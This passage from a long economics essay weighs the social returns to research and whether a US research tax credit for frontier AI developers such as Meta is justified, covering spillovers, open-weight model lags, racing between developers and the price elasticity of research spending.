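The estimated social return may be too low in other respects. The method counts only gains to other firms in the sample, so it misses gains to unlisted companies and any value consumers get beyond the price they pay.

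### The economy-wide calculation

*A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2022), by the economists Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers, estimates the social return to research without tracing who learned from whom. In one version of their argument, they imagine a country that stops all its research for a year and then resumes exactly where it left off.

If a country stopped all research for a year, it would save that year's research spending, which in the United States is about 2.7% of output. But every later discovery would come a year late, so income from then on would be lower by one year's growth. US income per person has grown by about 1.8% a year over the long run, and the basic calculation assumes that all of this growth comes from research.

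For every $100 of national income, then, the country saves $2.70 once and loses $1.80 a year forever. At a discount rate of 5%, a permanent $1.80 a year is worth $1.80 ÷ 0.05 = $36 today. Each dollar of research is therefore worth $36 ÷ $2.70, or about $13.30. In general:

benefit ÷ cost = (growth rate ÷ discount rate) ÷ (research share of output)

This leaves out economic growth, which makes the $1.80 larger every year. But the pause also postpones all later research spending, which is growing too. The two adjustments cancel, so the short formula holds as long as growth and the research share stay constant.

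The ratio depends heavily on the discount rate. It is 19 at 3.5%, which Jones and Summers give as the British government's rate, and 9.5 at 7%, which they give as the American one. The benefit would equal the cost only at a rate of 67%, which is close to the 58% from the firm-level work. This agreement is partly expected, since Lucking and colleagues show that in a standard growth model the social return also depends on the growth rate divided by the research share. But they estimated the 58% from company data, without using national growth, so the agreement is still some evidence for the figures.

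### How the ratio falls to 4

The calculation ignores the delay before research pays off. About 63% of US research spending goes to developing particular products, for which Jones and Summers assume a three-year delay. They assume six years for applied research and 20 for basic research, which isn't aimed at a particular use. Allowing for the weighted average delay of 6.5 years cuts the ratio to 9.6.

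A more serious objection is that many discoveries are useless until somebody invests in applying them. A better chip design raises output only after a company has equipped a factory to make the chip and other companies have bought it. If growth needs both the research and the investment, an estimate of the return should count both as costs.

Jones and Summers estimate the cost of capital investment in two ways. The first uses net private investment in the United States, which averages 4% of output. Adding the 2.7% spent on research brings the total cost to 6.7%. The second uses the ratio of capital to annual output, which is about $3.50 to $1. To keep that ratio steady while output grows 1.8% a year, new capital must equal 3.5 × 1.8% = 6.3% of output. Adding research brings the total cost to 9% of output, or $9 for every $100. Dividing the $36 benefit by $9 gives a return of $4 per $1 spent,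 which is their most cautious figure.

| Assumption | Benefit per $1 of cost |
|---|---|
| Immediate benefits, research costs only | $13.30 |
| Venture capital counted as a research cost | $12.00 |
| Average delay of 6.5 years | $9.60 |
| Average delay of 10 years | $8.10 |
| Average delay of 20 years | $4.90 |
| Net private investment counted as a cost | $5.30 |
| All the capital that growth requires counted as a cost | $4.00 |

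The $4 is the return on a dollar of combined spending, 70 cents of which goes to buildings and machines, not the return on a dollar of research. Subtracting the $6.30 of capital from the $36 benefit, instead of counting it as part of the investment, leaves $29.70 for $2.70 of research, which is 11 to 1 before deducting the upkeep of the extra capital. The $4 is also unrelated to the ratio of four in the firm-level work, which compares a social return with a private one. The two are easy to confuse because Lucking and colleagues describe their own ratio as $4 of social benefit for each $1 of research.

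Jones and Summers say that it is difficult to find an average return below $4 per dollar spent, even under very conservative assumptions. This holds when their corrections are applied one at a time, but combining them gives lower returns. If all capital investment is counted as a cost and research takes ten years to pay off, the return on research and investment together is about $3.30. If we also assume that half of all growth would have happened without any research or investment, the return is about $1.70. The benefit still exceeds the cost, but the ratio is far below 13 to 1.

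Other corrections raise the estimate. Official statistics tend to overstate inflation, and so understate growth, because they miss improvements in products. Correcting for a bias of 0.65 percentage points a year raises the ratio from 13 to 18. National income also captures little of the value of longer lives, although around 30% of US research is medical. With adjustments like these, Jones and Summers estimate a return of $20 or more per dollar spent.

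These estimates do not separately subtract harm. If a new chemical process raises output and poisons a river, they count the added output as a benefit of research but omit the damage to the river unless it lowers someone's measured income. The firm-level method has the same gap. This may not matter much for most research, but neither method can settle the value of a field where the main dispute is about harm.

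### Whether the next dollar does as well

A tax credit pays for some additional research, so its value depends on the return on that research, which could be much lower than the average return. If firms do the best projects first, the extra projects will be worse or will duplicate work that someone is already doing.

This objection applies fully to the economy-wide ratio but only partly to the firm-level estimates, which measure the effects of small changes in the amount of research. One reply from Jones and Summers is that nobody can pick the best projects in advance. They cite a study of a venture capital firm where partners' initial scores for investments barely predicted which start-ups would succeed. If investors can't rank projects, the next project should be about as good as the average one. This argument is more convincing for basic research than for routine product development, where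 a firm usually has some idea of what it will get.

Their other reply is a formula from a growth model:

return on the next dollar = average return × σ ÷ (1 + (σ − θ) × growth rate ÷ discount rate)

Here σ is the percentage increase in discoveries when research effort rises by 1%. The other unknown, θ, describes how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if existing knowledge makes the next discovery easier and can turn negative if the easy discoveries run out. The model has to match observed growth, so choosing θ also fixes σ, at 0.9 × (1 − θ). The 0.9 is income growth of 1.8% divided by research effort growth of 2%, for which Jones and Summers use the growth rate of the US labor force since 1960.

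If θ is 0, then σ is 0.9, and the next dollar returns $9, or 68% of the average. If θ is 0.75, then σ is about 0.23, so doubling research would raise the rate of discovery by only 17%, and the next dollar returns $3.70. Jones and Summers try values that give returns from $3.70 to $11.40, and they say the literature gives no clear guidance on which value is right.

These figures build on the $13.30 and so leave out delays and capital. In the worst case, an extra $2.70 of research yields about $10 of benefits and needs about $1.75 of new capital, so each dollar spent on the two together returns about $2.20. That is well above break-even, though it is a sixth of the $13.30.

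### What an average can hide

The economy-wide method credits research with growth that may have come from elsewhere. At the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, for example, productivity kept rising without any formal investment, apparently because the workers got better at their jobs. Jones and Summers answer that this kind of learning usually follows the introduction of a new product or process, which itself took research. They add that an idea someone has while driving to work still costs money to develop. For gains that cost nothing, they suggest scaling the ratio down by the share of growth those gains account for, though nobody knows how large that share is.

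A few enormous successes could also account for most of the average. If one project in a hundred returns $1,240 per dollar and the other 99 return 90 cents each, the average is about $13.30 even though almost every project loses money. Jones and Summers can fairly reply that their method counts the failures, unlike case studies of famous inventions such as hybrid corn, which returned about $7 per dollar. And if nobody can identify the winner beforehand, subsidizing all hundred is sensible. But we can then infer little about any one field from the average. The writer Matt Clancy similarly points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that the result applies to government and private research combined.

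The firm-level studies do find differences between kinds of firms. Bloom and colleagues found that smaller firms have lower social returns because they work in technological niches, where fewer others can use what they learn. They also found more business stealing in pharmaceuticals than in computer hardware or medical devices, arguably because drug companies develop close copies of each other's products. In the update, spillovers had about a 35% larger effect on productivity in manufacturing than elsewhere, but the difference was weakly significant.

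All these estimates use past data, and growth has slowed. US output per hour grew by 2.3% a year from 1950 to 2004 and by 1.4% from 2005 to 2018. Using 1.4% instead of 1.8% in the economy-wide formula lowers the ratio from 13.3 to 10.4. The economist Nils Lehr reasons that if research spending has held steady while growth has slowed, research must have become less productive. He finds that this is partly because research resources are divided less efficiently among firms.

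Lucking and colleagues nonetheless found little change in the social return. Using national figures for output and research, they estimated it at 64% in 1985 and 61% in 2015. Their explanation is that raising output by 1% takes more research than it used to, but 1% of a larger economy is also worth more. The return stays roughly level if the two increase at a similar rate.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

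Most of the recent estimates are for government-funded research, so they affect the case for the research credit only indirectly. The best known comes from Fieldhouse and Mertens's *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (2026). *CHIPS Act Could Boost US Productivity* (2025), by the Washington think tank ITIF, reports it as a social return of 140% to 210% on federal research outside defense. Fieldhouse and Mertens say that their estimate broadly agrees with the evidence on private and total research, but even 140% is more than twice the firm-level 58%. A government also tends to fund different work from a company, such as basic science that no firm could profit from, so it would be a mistake to apply the higher figure to a corporate tax credit.

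Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026), a review of the evidence, gives a range of £5 to £20 in social value for each £1 of research. The range comes from Jones and Summers, so it isn't new support for the economy-wide calculation. The review also describes more independent evidence, from a 2021 study by Kyle Myers and Lauren Lanahan of US Energy Department grants to small businesses. Because only some states matched the federal grants, some firms received extra money for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. For every patent that a grant recipient produced, other inventors produced about three more. This suggests that spillovers are large, though a count of patents doesn't measure their value.

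Some of the benefit also goes abroad. De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues estimate in *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* that the worldwide return to US public research outside defense is about twice the domestic return. Which figure a policymaker should use depends on whether they count gains to people in other countries.

Researchers have not agreed on a figure for the social return to research. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a network of American economists, has started a project to narrow the range of estimates. Its *Pop-Up Journal* page says that studies still differ substantially and that the answer may depend on the context. The Federation of American Scientists' *Research Agenda* calls the estimates "wildly different" and objects that researchers rarely establish what would have happened without the funding.

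Evaluating the research credit, however, doesn't require a precise estimate. By the Congressional Research Service's figures, the credit lowers the pretax return that a project needs from 6.5% to 4.6%. It therefore brings in projects whose returns are up to about two percentage points below what they would need without the credit, and spillovers worth two points a year would make up the difference. The firm-level estimates put the gap between social and private returns at 44 points. Even if they were several times too high, the extra research would still be worth doing, provided it was typical of past research and harmed nobody.

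## Testing whether those estimates apply to frontier AI

The firm-level estimates come mostly from manufacturers, and the economy-wide ones average over all research, so neither gives a figure for frontier developers. The next best approach is to examine how knowledge leaves these companies and who gains from it, then subtract the profits they take from each other.

### Papers and people

The transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, is an unusually clear example of a spillover. Researchers at Google published its design in 2017. OpenAI used it for its GPT models without paying Google and became one of Google's main rivals.

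Google might not publish that paper today. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, now waits six months before releasing papers it considers strategic. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports researchers' claims that the company also withheld results that showed its own models doing worse or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Six months is longer than some estimates of how far AI imitators trail the leaders, though it would be a trivial delay in most industries.

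Other developers have become more secretive too. In 2025, developers withheld the training code for 80 of 95 notable models and made it open source for four, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In 2020, about as many models had open-source training code as had it withheld. Developers' average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year. Part of that fall may come from new scoring criteria and newly added companies, and many of the criteria cover information that would be of little use to a rival, such as usage policies. But developers were most secretive about training data and computing, which rivals would very much want to know about.

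Academic publishing has moved in the other direction. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) covers 56,800 papers from five leading conferences and finds that the share of empirical papers with good documentation rose from 8% in 2014 to 43% in 2024. These figures include only published work, though, and the study suggests that companies may have become more reluctant to publish the research closest to their products.

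An embargo doesn't stop a researcher from taking a job elsewhere. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that high staff turnover spreads AI knowledge quickly between organizations and countries, and Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) describes DeepMind's struggle to keep its top researchers. Someone who leaves may not take the code, but will remember which experiments failed, and the new employer can avoid paying to repeat them. Some of the benefit goes to the researcher as a higher salary, but it is still a spillover because the old employer gets none of it. This channel is probably important, but there is little evidence on its size.

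### What rivals can learn from a finished model

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. To compare models, Epoch combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better.

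The estimated lag depends partly on the phrase "not significantly better." Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. That is higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025, at 150.0, but lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November, at about 153.5. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI's main test can treat a small shortfall like this as a tie. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the average lag grows to six months.

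| Measure | Estimated open-weight lag |
|---|---|
| Overall capability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Overall capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| The same period, stricter test | 6 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cyber capability, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The last two figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. Epoch AI acknowledges that the four-month figure is probably too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that the real gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show. Even if the four-month figure is doubled to eight, developers have their inventions to themselves for only a short time.

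The open models are also good enough to compete for paying customers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that recent Chinese open models can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth.

Followers also do their own research, so a short lag doesn't prove that they are copying. Developers' reports of distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, are better evidence of copying. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to the law and policy site Just Security. Both companies have a commercial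 interest in making the practice sound serious, and a count of exchanges doesn't measure how much the rivals' models improved.

The potential savings are large because most of the cost of a new model goes to finding out what works. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024, only about 10% of it on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other exploratory work. A follower that could skip three quarters of the exploration would pay about $1.6 billion for the same result.

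If followers do save this way, final runs should take up a larger share of their budgets than of leaders' budgets. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, another Chinese developer, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's share fits the prediction, but Z.ai's barely does. Excluding MiniMax's Hailuo models lowers its share to about 12%, though Denain and Wu consider that figure a lower bound. They call the evidence inconclusive, which is reasonable because it covers only three companies.

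### What users gain

Competition passes some of the benefit on to customers. The previous year's edition of the Stanford index reported that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Better chips account for some of the decline, so it isn't all a spillover from AI research. But the decline makes it hard for a developer to keep earning much from an older model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* adds that capabilities now limited to the leading models are likely to be widely available in less than a year.

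Users can also gain far more than they pay. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, offered each of about 1,900 American users a random sum between $1 and $500 to give up all AI chatbots for a month. They estimated from the share who accepted at each price that the average user would need $124.50. This comes to $172 billion a year for 115 million users, up from $116 billion in mid-2025. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker, *What is generative AI worth?*, put the figure at $183 billion in July 2026.

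The firm-level estimates leave out this kind of gain, so they may understate the value of AI research more than the value of research on, say, machine parts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the $172 billion with worldwide consumer revenue of $14.2 billion, which would mean developers collect no more than 8% of the value American consumers get. But the revenue figure is for 2025, and sales have grown very fast since.

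The $183 billion doesn't measure the return on research, mainly because the survey asked about losing every chatbot at once, whereas a tax credit pays for a somewhat better chatbot or an earlier one. The offers were also hypothetical, and people don't always do what they say they would. The average depends heavily on a minority of enthusiasts, since half of users would give up the tools for about $11 a month. About $31 billion of the increase up to March 2026 came from a higher value per user, which better models could explain. Between March and July, the value per user fell slightly, and the total grew only because more people used the tools.

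### AI as a general-purpose technology

Some economists think AI deserves more support than other research because it is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that leads its users to make their own inventions. Electric power is the standard example. The developer of an AI model invests too little because it gets paid for access to the model but not for the new hospital scheduling system that somebody designs around it. The hospital also invests too little because it ignores how its own efforts make better models more valuable.

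Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern go further in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (2019), suggesting that deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, is also a new method of invention. Hybrid corn was valuable in this way because it gave breeders a method for producing varieties suited to each region. If AI does the same for chemistry and medicine, its spillovers include part of the value of what those fields discover with it.

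*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, explores what happens when machines take over tasks in research itself. In their models, automation can raise growth permanently and, in extreme cases, make it explode. But the tasks that remain hard to automate can hold everything else back. A simple version of the point, for tasks that have to be done one after another, is

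speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ k)

where s is the share of research time that AI can help with and k is how many times faster it makes that part. If AI does half the work ten times faster, the whole project goes only 1.8 times faster, because the other half takes as long as ever. If AI can help with 90% of the work, the speed-up is 5.3. The case for extra support therefore depends on how much of research AI can really take over.

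So far, gains from AI are easier to find in particular jobs than in the economy as a whole. Rinehart (2026) told a Senate committee in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* that randomized trials and other studies now cover customer support, software, legal work and writing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite findings of faster and better work in such settings, but say that the effects do not yet fully show up in official statistics. In *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, Fruits and Stout (2026) treat a measurable gain in total output as an open question, even though people have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer.

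AI's small share of working time may explain the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate that AI supports between 1% and 7% of work hours. If it made those hours 25% more productive, national output would rise by at most 1.75%, probably spread over several years. Economists also disagree about future gains. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) reports that Daron Acemoglu finds it hard to arrive at very large gains for the whole economy, while Brynjolfsson sees the potential for massive ones.

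The evidence on science is similarly mixed. *More papers, fewer breakthroughs* finds that the number of scientific papers using AI has risen sharply in almost every discipline, but asks whether easier publishing will make scientists less willing to attempt risky, long-term work. Developers may also keep the best research tools for themselves. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research in-house, and a fifth expected a public release. If companies do keep these models in-house, the spillovers from this method of invention will be smaller than the theory suggests.

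Even if AI could transform research, that wouldn't by itself justify a larger credit for developers. The obstacle may lie with the companies using AI, and a drug company that develops its own methods for using it can already claim the research credit for that work. The general-purpose argument is a good reason not to assume that AI's spillovers are below average, but a much weaker reason to give frontier developers a larger credit than other firms get.

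### Duplicated work and profit taken from rivals

Secrecy reduces spillovers and also wastes money, because companies that can't read about each other's failures repeat them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* counts five laboratories at the frontier of AI computing in late 2025 and reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. If five developers each spend $1 billion to learn that the same training method fails, $4 billion of that spending is duplicated.

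Some of the repetition is useful, because five teams may try five different methods, and customers pay less when they can choose between five suppliers. But nobody outside the companies can see how much their experiments overlap, so the amount of waste is unknown.

AI developers also have many opportunities to take business from each other. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' survey, the average respondent used 2.6 different AI products, and users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did not differ significantly in how much they valued AI. When products are such close substitutes, a developer that moves slightly ahead can win many customers while making each of them only slightly better off. The firm-level research attributed about three quarters of the average firm's private return to profit taken from rivals, and the share could well be higher for AI developers.

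Business stealing can lead developers to race and do too much research, even if speed carries no danger. For example, two developers might both be about to release a model that would raise the $183 billion of yearly user gains by 5%. Having it a month earlier would be worth about $0.8 billion to users. Either developer could release a month sooner by spending another $1 billion, and a month's lead would shift $1.5 billion of profit to it from its rival.

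Spending $1 billion to hurry gains a company $1.5 billion if its rival waits and avoids a $1.5 billion loss if its rival hurries. Both companies therefore hurry, neither gets ahead, and together they spend $2 billion to provide users with $0.8 billion in benefits. A tax credit would make hurrying slightly cheaper and add to the waste.

The result depends on how much better the new model is. If it raised users' gains by 20%, the extra month would be worth about $3 billion, enough to cover the cost of the race. Gains to businesses, to users abroad and to later research would also count in its favor. Racing therefore doesn't prove that developers do too much research. But rapid imitation is not purely a reason for a subsidy, because a lead of only a few months has opposing effects. It discourages research by lowering the return on any one model, but it also forces a developer to start on the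 next model at once.

### Experiments and computing capacity

So far, "AI research" has covered two different kinds of spending. An experiment that shows why a training method fails produces knowledge that any number of companies can use at the same time once they learn of it, while a chip can do only one company's work at a time. If a developer buys 100,000 more chips to serve its customers or to run a known method on a larger scale, most of the benefit goes to the developer and its paying customers.

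The distinction is not always clear. Developers may learn from the first very large training run whether a method still works at that size, and rivals learn something just from seeing it succeed, though they learn much less from the tenth run with the same method.

The distinction affects a large part of developers' budgets. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion and cites a report that it spent $4.1 billion on training models. Even that $4.1 billion covers both experiments and final training runs. The general estimates offer little support for subsidizing the hardware, because economists derived them from companies' reported research spending, which mostly leaves out equipment when companies buy it.

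A tax claim that combines experiments and chips can seem to justify the credit even if the chips have no spillovers. Suppose a company claims $2 billion of experiments and $8 billion of chips. If the experiments have the average gap of 44 percentage points between social and private return and the chips have none, the gap for the whole claim is still almost 9 points. That is well above the roughly two points that would justify the credit, even though four fifths of the money went to chips. Meta's claim for its chips raises this problem, whatever the IRS decides about its legality.

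### Gains that go abroad

Some of the largest beneficiaries of American AI research are foreign companies. The laboratories that Anthropic accuses of distillation are all Chinese, as are the developers of most of the leading open-weight models in Epoch AI's data. Researchers also take knowledge across borders. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a finding that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had studied in China as undergraduates. The United States has long benefited from such movement, but Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017.

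When the US government spends taxpayers' money, it may count only what Americans get back, for example when an American start-up downloads a Chinese model for free. It should also treat business stealing as a national gain when OpenAI takes profit from a foreign rival, but not when it takes profit from Anthropic. Sales that an American developer loses to a foreign imitator are likewise a national loss, even if the world is better off. This gives the government a reason, separate from spillovers, to help its developers beat foreign companies, but other governments can respond with subsidies of their own.

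### Which way the evidence leans

The evidence suggests that the benefits of a frontier developer's experiments spill over to others at least as much as those of average research. Rivals catch up within months and users gain a great deal that they don't pay for, and together these effects probably outweigh the decline in publishing. But the evidence supports this conclusion only modestly, because none of these measurements is an estimate of the social return. Even the best of them, the survey of users, measures the value of all AI tools together rather than the value of the next improvement.

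The credit for experiments could just about be justified even if the gap between social and private returns were a tenth of the usual 44 percentage points and half of that benefit went abroad. But a wasteful race could make the gap negative, and this possibility is more serious in AI than in most industries. The spillover case for subsidizing chips that run or scale a known method is weak, and the evidence for this conclusion is firmer than the evidence on experiments.

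## Judging whether a tax break changes how much AI research is done

Some critics of the credit argue that private investors already fund AI research so generously that it will happen with or without another 5.5 cents on the dollar. These critics don't dispute that the research benefits others besides the companies doing it. The House Democrats who wrote to the Treasury argued similarly when they objected to subsidizing data centers that companies would have built anyway.

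### How much private money there is

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. For the whole year, Amazon plans to spend $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion, for a total of $720–740 billion. The research credit costs the government about $38 billion a year across all companies in the country, roughly 5% of the four companies' planned spending.

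Developers without a large older business have also raised money from investors. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had raised $30 billion, and OpenAI announced a $122 billion funding round the following month.

The largest companies take in a great deal of cash, but they now invest nearly all of it. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies invested $496.7 billion and took in $498 billion in cash from their operations, according to the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). A year earlier, their operations brought in $144.3 billion more than they invested. Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta have stopped buying back their own shares, on which they spent more than $66 billion in the first nine months of 2025.

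These figures are also a poor measure of research because they don't show how much anyone spends on experiments. Most of the capital spending goes to chips, buildings and power equipment, and much of that equipment is used to serve customers. The most visible investment is therefore in the part of AI development where the case for spillovers is weakest.

### Why ample capital doesn't settle the question

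Suppose a developer can raise unlimited money from investors who want a return of 8%. It has three possible research projects, each costing $100 million, with private returns of 30%, 12% and 7%. It does the first two and drops the third. If other companies would have learned enough from the third project to bring its social return to 20%, society has lost a worthwhile project, even though the developer could have raised the money for it.

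Ample capital is a reason to reject the argument that research needs subsidies because good projects fail for lack of financing. It doesn't affect the separate argument for subsidies based on spillovers, because heavy investment shows only that investors expect high private returns. The social returns could be higher or lower.

But the critics are right that most of the credit would go to research the developer was going to do anyway. A 5.5% credit would make the third project worth doing, since $107 million on an outlay of $94.5 million is a return of 13%. The developer would claim the credit on all three projects, however, which would cost the government $16.5 million, including $11 million for the two projects that didn't need it.

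That $11 million moves from taxpayers to the developer's shareholders, so society doesn't lose it the way it loses money spent on a failed project. But the government has to raise the money through taxes, which discourage work and investment. The larger the share of the credit that adds no research, the more valuable the research it does add has to be to make up for the lost work and investment.

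### How strongly research responds to its price

Nobody can list the projects that a company would have dropped. Economists instead measure how research spending changes when taxes make it cheaper or dearer, and express the result as a price elasticity:

elasticity = percentage increase in research ÷ percentage fall in its after-tax cost

An elasticity of 1 means that a 10% fall in the cost of research leads firms to spend 10% more on it. (Economists usually put a minus sign in front, since cost and research move in opposite directions.) In an influential early study of nine rich countries from 1979 to 1997, Bloom, Griffith and Van Reenen estimated a long-run elasticity close to 1, as Bozio, Irac and Py report.

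More recent studies of individual firms mostly find a stronger response. The cleanest design comes from Britain, which offers smaller companies a more generous tax break than large ones. In 2008, the government raised the size limit for the generous scheme from €43 million of assets to €86 million, along with similar limits on sales and staff. A firm with €85 million of assets is similar to one with €87 million but was more likely to get the better terms, so the tax break is the likely cause of any later difference in their research.

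Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2020) made this comparison with confidential tax records in *Do tax incentives increase firm innovation?* Research more than doubled in the firms below the limit, and patenting rose by about 60%. They calculate that Britain's tax relief as a whole led to about $2 of research for each $1 it cost. In the published version, their estimate of the elasticity is about 4.

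The economist Nirupama Rao studied the American credit using changes in the law during the 1980s that altered the credit's value by different amounts for different firms. She found an elasticity of 2. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the credit raises research investment by 8.6% to 34.3%, depending on whether the elasticity is 1, 2 or 4.

Applying any of these figures directly to Meta would be a mistake, because the firm-level studies mostly measure smaller companies. *How effective are R&D tax incentives?* (Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues, 2025) shows how much firm size matters. It uses data from 19 countries for 2000 to 2021, with firms grouped by country, industry and size. It compares how each group's research changed when its country changed the tax rules with the trend for firms of the same size and industry elsewhere.

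The elasticity was 1.3 for small firms, 1.0 for medium-sized ones and only 0.3 for large ones. The figure for large firms was not statistically distinguishable from zero, though its margin of error also makes an elasticity of 1 unlikely. Large firms that do a lot of research for their size showed essentially no response. Large firms were about 12% of the companies doing research but did about 70% of it, so a study that counts every company equally will overstate the effect on total research. Weighting firms by their importance, Appelt and colleagues estimate that $1 of tax relief leads to about 60 cents of extra research.

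They suggest two reasons for the difference. Small firms are more often short of money, and banks don't accept spending on scientists' salaries as collateral. A company built around research also can't easily replace it with alternatives such as better machines from a supplier. Both reasons suggest a weak response from a profitable frontier developer. If the company thinks its survival depends on the next model, it is unlikely to drop an experiment because it costs 5% more.

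### Evidence that large firms do respond

Evidence from 2022, when American companies lost expensing, suggests a much larger response to tax changes. Cowx and her co-authors found that the most research-intensive public companies in their sample cut research by 11.6% in the first year. Moving from expensing to the five-year rule raised the after-tax cost of $100 of research by 3.9%, from $79 to about $82.10. Taken at face value, these figures imply an elasticity of about 3, whereas Appelt and colleagues find that this kind of firm hardly responds.

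Cash may explain part of the response. The change added $18.90 to a company's first-year tax bill for each $100 of research, although the company would recover that money over the following years. Companies also reduced share buybacks and capital investment, which suggests they were looking for money to pay the bill. Some may have stopped labeling borderline work as research because the label had become expensive. The episode shows that large companies notice how the tax code treats research. It is weaker evidence that they would respond as strongly to a 5.5% credit, which involves much less cash up front.

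The response to a tax break also depends on the kind of spending. Appelt and colleagues found that tax breaks had a large effect on spending on research equipment and buildings, and that the effect was similar for firms of all sizes. Large firms responded weakly in wages and materials. Frontier developers spend unusually heavily on computing, so they may respond more than other large companies. But the response would come mostly in hardware, where the case for spillovers is weak. Unless Meta's "pilot model" claim succeeds, the credit also excludes hardware that a company buys.

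An earlier stage of the same project, described in VoxEU's *Effectiveness of R&D tax incentives in OECD economies*, similarly found that tax breaks had almost twice as large an effect on product development as on research. So even when a credit brings in more work, that work is likely to be close to the market, where a company keeps more of the gains.

### What the credit buys from a company of Meta's size

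Take a company that would spend $57 billion on research without the credit, the same amount that Meta reported for 2025. If all of it qualifies, the marginal subsidy is 5.5% and the elasticity is 1, the company does about $3.1 billion more research:

$57 billion × 5.5% × 1 = $3.1 billion

If Meta's spending holds steady from year to year, the simplified formula gives it a credit of about $3.1 billion as well, so the government gets about $1 of extra research for each $1 of credit. Meta's actual credit for 2025 was $3.9 billion, partly because its claims were growing quickly. At that amount, the government gets about 80 cents of extra research for each $1 of credit.

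The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Extra research | Extra research per $1 of credit |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.1 billion | $1.00 |
| Elasticity of 2, as Rao found | $6.3 billion | $2.00 |
| Subsidy measured against the after-tax cost of research (7%) | $4.0 billion | $1.30 |
| Only $44 billion of the research qualifies | $2.4 billion | $1.00 |
| Elasticity of 0.3, the estimate for large firms | $0.9 billion | $0.30 |

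The third row compares the 5.5 cents with the 79 cents that a dollar of research costs after the deduction, which helps the case for the credit. The fourth row uses the earlier estimate of how much Meta must have claimed, which lowers both the extra research and the credit.

The elasticity makes by far the most difference, and for a company like Meta, 0.3 is better supported than 2. The 0.3 estimate comes from a group that includes any firm with at least 250 employees, and Meta is hundreds of times that size, so its elasticity may be even lower. It could also be higher. Most of the data come from outside the United States and from years before the AI boom, and no study has measured how frontier developers in particular respond.

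All these estimates also count what companies report as research, which is not always new work. A study of Chinese firms, which Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite, found that about 30% of the increase in reported research after a tax change was existing spending relabeled as research. If the IRS rejects Meta's treatment of its data centers, the credit on the chips in them would be an expensive example of the same relabeling.

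A credit can be worthwhile even if each dollar of it brings in less than $1 of research. At an elasticity of 0.3, $1 of credit brings in 30 cents of research, and most of the rest goes to shareholders. If raising that dollar in taxes costs the economy 25 cents in lost activity, an invented but not unrealistic figure, the spillovers from the 30 cents of research must be worth at least 25 cents in today's money. If the research has the usual gap of 44 percentage points a year between its social and private returns, its spillovers reach that value within about two years. At an elasticity of zero, the credit can't meet this test because it produces no extra research and therefore no spillovers.

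### When the subsidy goes into pay and prices

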